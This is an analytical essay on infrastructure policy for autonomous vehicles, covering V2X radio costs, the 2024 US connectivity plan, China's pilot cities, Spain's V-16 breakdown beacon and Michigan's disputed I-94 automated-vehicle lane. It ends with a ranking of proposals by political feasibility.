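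A government can end the standoff by making receivers compulsory. The US vehicle safety regulator proposed this for new cars and light trucks under President Obama but dropped the proposal under President Trump (Connecticut Public, 2024). John Bozzella, who heads the car makers' main trade group, told Connecticut Public that "regulatory uncertainty" had held the technology back.

Agencies that bought radios early had reason to regret it, because regulators later phased out the technology. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates American radio spectrum, reserved 75 megahertz for road safety messages, but few cars ever used it. In 2020 the commission reassigned 45 megahertz to wifi and kept the other 30 for C-V2X, which cannot exchange messages with the older radios. In November 2024 it adopted final rules for C-V2X and gave users of the older radios about two years to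 stop using them.

Tennessee had 125 of the older units on a 28-mile stretch of Interstate 24. USDOT (2025) puts the cost of converting them at about $1.8 million, or $14,400 each. It puts the cost of a new unit at no more than $13,250, made up of $5,250 for the unit and $8,000 for set-up and testing, so converting an old unit cost more than installing a new one. An agency that had waited to install units would have avoided the conversion cost.

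Connected arrow boards largely avoid this problem. They report over the mobile network, and drivers receive the warning through a phone or navigation system they already own, so one board is useful to thousands of people from the first day a crew uses it.

### The American plan of 2024

In August 2024 the US Department of Transportation published *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, a national plan for vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. It aims for equipment on a fifth of the National Highway System by 2028 and on all of it by 2036. But the plan is explicitly non-binding, so it doesn't require states to buy transmitters or car makers to fit receivers. In June 2024 the department awarded nearly $60 million for V2X projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah. That is a useful sum for trials but a small fraction of what it would cost to equip the whole highway system.

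The rest of the money would have to come from states or from Congress. The law that funded federal transport programmes was due to expire at the end of September 2026. Its proposed successor in the House, the BUILD America 250 Act, would authorise $580 billion over five years, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026) reported in mid-September that negotiations had run into difficulties over the summer and that more work remained. Even under a generous law, states would decide how to spend much of the money, and they would have to weigh radios against other needs, such as bridges and potholes.

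Security rules may change which equipment agencies and car makers can buy. *Connected Vehicle Security Act bill seeks to ban use of technologies* (Abbott, 2026) describes a bill that would ban connected-vehicle technology from potential adversaries of the United States. A ban could protect cars from foreign interference, but it would also give buyers another reason to wait until they knew which suppliers they could use.

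The plan therefore does little to end the standoff. It gives car makers some help in planning by showing where the department would like transmitters, but neither side can rely on the other to act.

### China's programme of vehicles, roads and cloud servers

China's government has tried to introduce connected vehicles and roadside equipment at the same time. In January 2024 five ministries invited cities to join a pilot programme for "vehicle-road-cloud integration", and in July they chose 20 cities or groups of cities for pilots planned to run until 2026. Roadside cameras and radar detect traffic, radios send the results to vehicles, and a shared server combines data from across the city.

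Under the programme, the ministries addressed the shortage of equipped cars by encouraging cities to install receivers in buses, taxis and official cars. They set a target of equipping half of new vehicles in those fleets. A city that controls its buses can equip them to receive signals from its transmitters without waiting for private buyers.

Chinese budgets are much larger than American ones. Beijing planned to spend 9.94 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, on a project covering some 6,050 junctions. That is about $230,000 a junction, more than four times the cost of Maryland's single junction, and includes the computers and network behind the roadside equipment. Wuhan announced a programme of about 17 billion yuan that also included smart parking and other facilities. Announced budgets can differ a lot from what cities eventually spend.

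China's industry ministry reported in 2024 that cities in earlier pilots had opened about 32,000 kilometres of road for testing and installed some 8,700 roadside units. These figures don't measure whether the equipment helps AVs.

Chinese companies' expansion abroad suggests that their robotaxis do not depend on equipped roads. Baidu, where Ng and Lin worked when they wrote their essay, and its rival WeRide have both taken robotaxis to the United Arab Emirates. Roadside equipment may let a car see round a corner in Beijing, but in the Emirates the same car has to drive safely without relying on China's network.

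Few other governments could copy the programme in full. It requires ministries, cities, telecoms companies and car makers to follow one plan, and cities must be willing to spend billions before they know the benefit.

### Spain's compulsory beacon

Spain requires drivers to buy a transmitter that warns others when their vehicle breaks down. Since 1 January 2026, they have had to mark a broken-down car, van, bus or lorry with a connected light called a V-16, which they switch on and put on the roof from inside the vehicle. The light sends its position to the same traffic platform that connected cones use, so other drivers get the warning without buying a new receiver.

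The traffic authority's case for the beacon rests on human safety. DGT (2025) says that about 25 people a year are hit and killed on Spanish roads after getting out of their vehicles. Some were on their way to put out a warning triangle, which the beacon replaces. AVs could use the beacon's warnings to change lanes before they reached a stationary car, but the government could justify the rule without mentioning AVs.

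The market sets the price of the beacons, and more than 200 models were on sale in late 2025. Most cost roughly €30 to €50, including at least 12 years of mobile connection. Equipping about 25 million cars at an assumed €40 each would cost drivers €1 billion, or about €83 million a year over 12 years. If the beacons prevented all 25 deaths every year, that would be €3.3 million for each death prevented. This estimate leaves out the injuries they should also prevent and the money saved on the triangles they replace.

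Drivers worried that the beacon would track them. The authority replied that the beacon sends a position only when somebody switches it on, and that it stores no name or number plate. The authority also denied rumours of monthly fees and of fines up to €30,000. There were also complaints about cost, because people who had bought an earlier model without a connection had to buy another one.

The actual fine is €80, so a driver who cared only about fines would buy a €40 beacon only if the chance of being fined once during the beacon's life were above 50 per cent. Just before the rule took effect, Spain's interior minister said that police would not issue fines at first, which made compliance depend even more on persuasion.

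Spain's beacon rule was easier to introduce because drivers already had to carry warning triangles, every driver could imagine breaking down, and the rule took nothing away from other road users. It would be harder to win public support for a compulsory V2X receiver, because its owner would benefit only where somebody had installed a transmitter.

### Michigan's dispute over a lane

Michigan's plan for Interstate 94 would require road space as well as money. According to MDOT's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project*, the corridor would take over the existing left-hand lane in each direction. Flexible posts would probably separate it from the other lanes, with openings at least 2,000 feet long for merging. The department considered using the shoulders or adding a lane, but rejected both for technical reasons and lack of space.

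All vehicles could use the lane at first. The state might later restrict it to connected and automated vehicles, once enough of them were using it. This would avoid reserving a nearly empty lane at the start, but drivers of other vehicles would later lose access to a lane they had been allowed to use.

The plan does not suit AVs very well. The department's definition of a connected and automated vehicle could include cars with driver assistance, so an AV in the restricted lane might still be following a human driver. State law requires lorries to stay in the right-hand lane, so long-distance automated lorries, which have the most to gain from a reserved lane, could not use this one.

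A 2021 Michigan law lets the state's transportation department designate roads for automated cars and charge a fee for using them. State senator Jeff Irwin voted against it and told eCurrent, a local magazine, that he did not see how it would benefit "people broadly". The federal environmental review of the I-94 project ended in the project's favour on 25 April 2025, according to the Federal Permitting Dashboard's page *I-94 CAV-C*.

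Less than a month later, the commissioners of Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor, voted unanimously to oppose both the corridor and any toll lanes in the county. TTNews' *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor* quotes their concerns about fair access, the environment and investments that might not meet residents' immediate needs. Michigan has no toll roads, and the commissioners feared that fees would burden people with low incomes the most. The state's transport department replied that it had no record of the county objecting during the official comment period.

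Private funding did not settle the argument. Michigan expected Cavnue to pay for construction, and Cavnue planned a 50-year concession. Residents would save on taxes but could lose free use of a lane that earlier taxes had built. Because a company with a long concession needs income from it, a promise that the fee will be optional is also harder to trust. The county's resolution does not bind the state, but legislators can see from it that they may lose support if they vote for the lane.

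Drivers sometimes accept a new restriction once they have experienced it. Stockholm charged vehicles to enter the city centre during a trial in 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but a narrow majority voted to keep it. People who paid got a quicker journey, and everyone in the centre had less traffic. Drivers queuing beside a lane reserved for AVs would get no comparable benefit, at least until AVs are common enough to take many cars out of the other lanes.

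### Ranking the proposals

The table ranks the changes by a judgement of how likely a government is to carry them out in the next few years, not by how much each would help an AV.

| Rank | Change | Who has to agree | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closure data checked against connected arrow boards | Road agencies and contractors | Staff time and scattered records |
| 2 | Connected cones and vests | Road agencies, contractors and workers | More devices to maintain; poor accuracy |
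| 3 | Roadside radios at difficult sites | Road agencies and car makers | Few equipped cars |
| 4 | Barriers and footbridges on fast roads | Road agencies and people living nearby | Cost of each site |
| 5 | Reserved freight lanes at night | Road authorities and freight companies | Few automated lorries |
| 6 | An existing busy lane reserved all day | State and national governments, local drivers | Delay to human drivers |
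| 7 | Fences and stricter crossing rules on city streets | City councils, police and pedestrians | Loss of freedom to walk |
| 8 | A general ban on human driving | Legislatures and most voters | Loss of mobility and choice |

Closure data comes first because an agency can require it in its own contracts, as Iowa did, without a new law or any action by car makers. Cones and vests come second for the same reason, but their extra value to an AV depends on accurate positions, which cost more to provide. Roadside radios carry the risk that a second party, which also has to act, won't do so. An agency can reduce that risk by renting a portable unit for a long, complicated work zone instead of installing radios along a whole highway.

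Barriers rank above reserved lanes because agencies already build them to protect people from human drivers. A lane reserved for freight at night could move up the ranking quickly if automated lorries became common. Reserving the same lane at rush hour would be much harder, even though the lane markings would cost no more.

A general ban on human driving would need little equipment on the road, but it ranks last because the public distrusts AVs and many places have no robotaxis. A ban in one district would rank higher, perhaps level with the busy reserved lane, if the district already had good public transport and several competing AV services.
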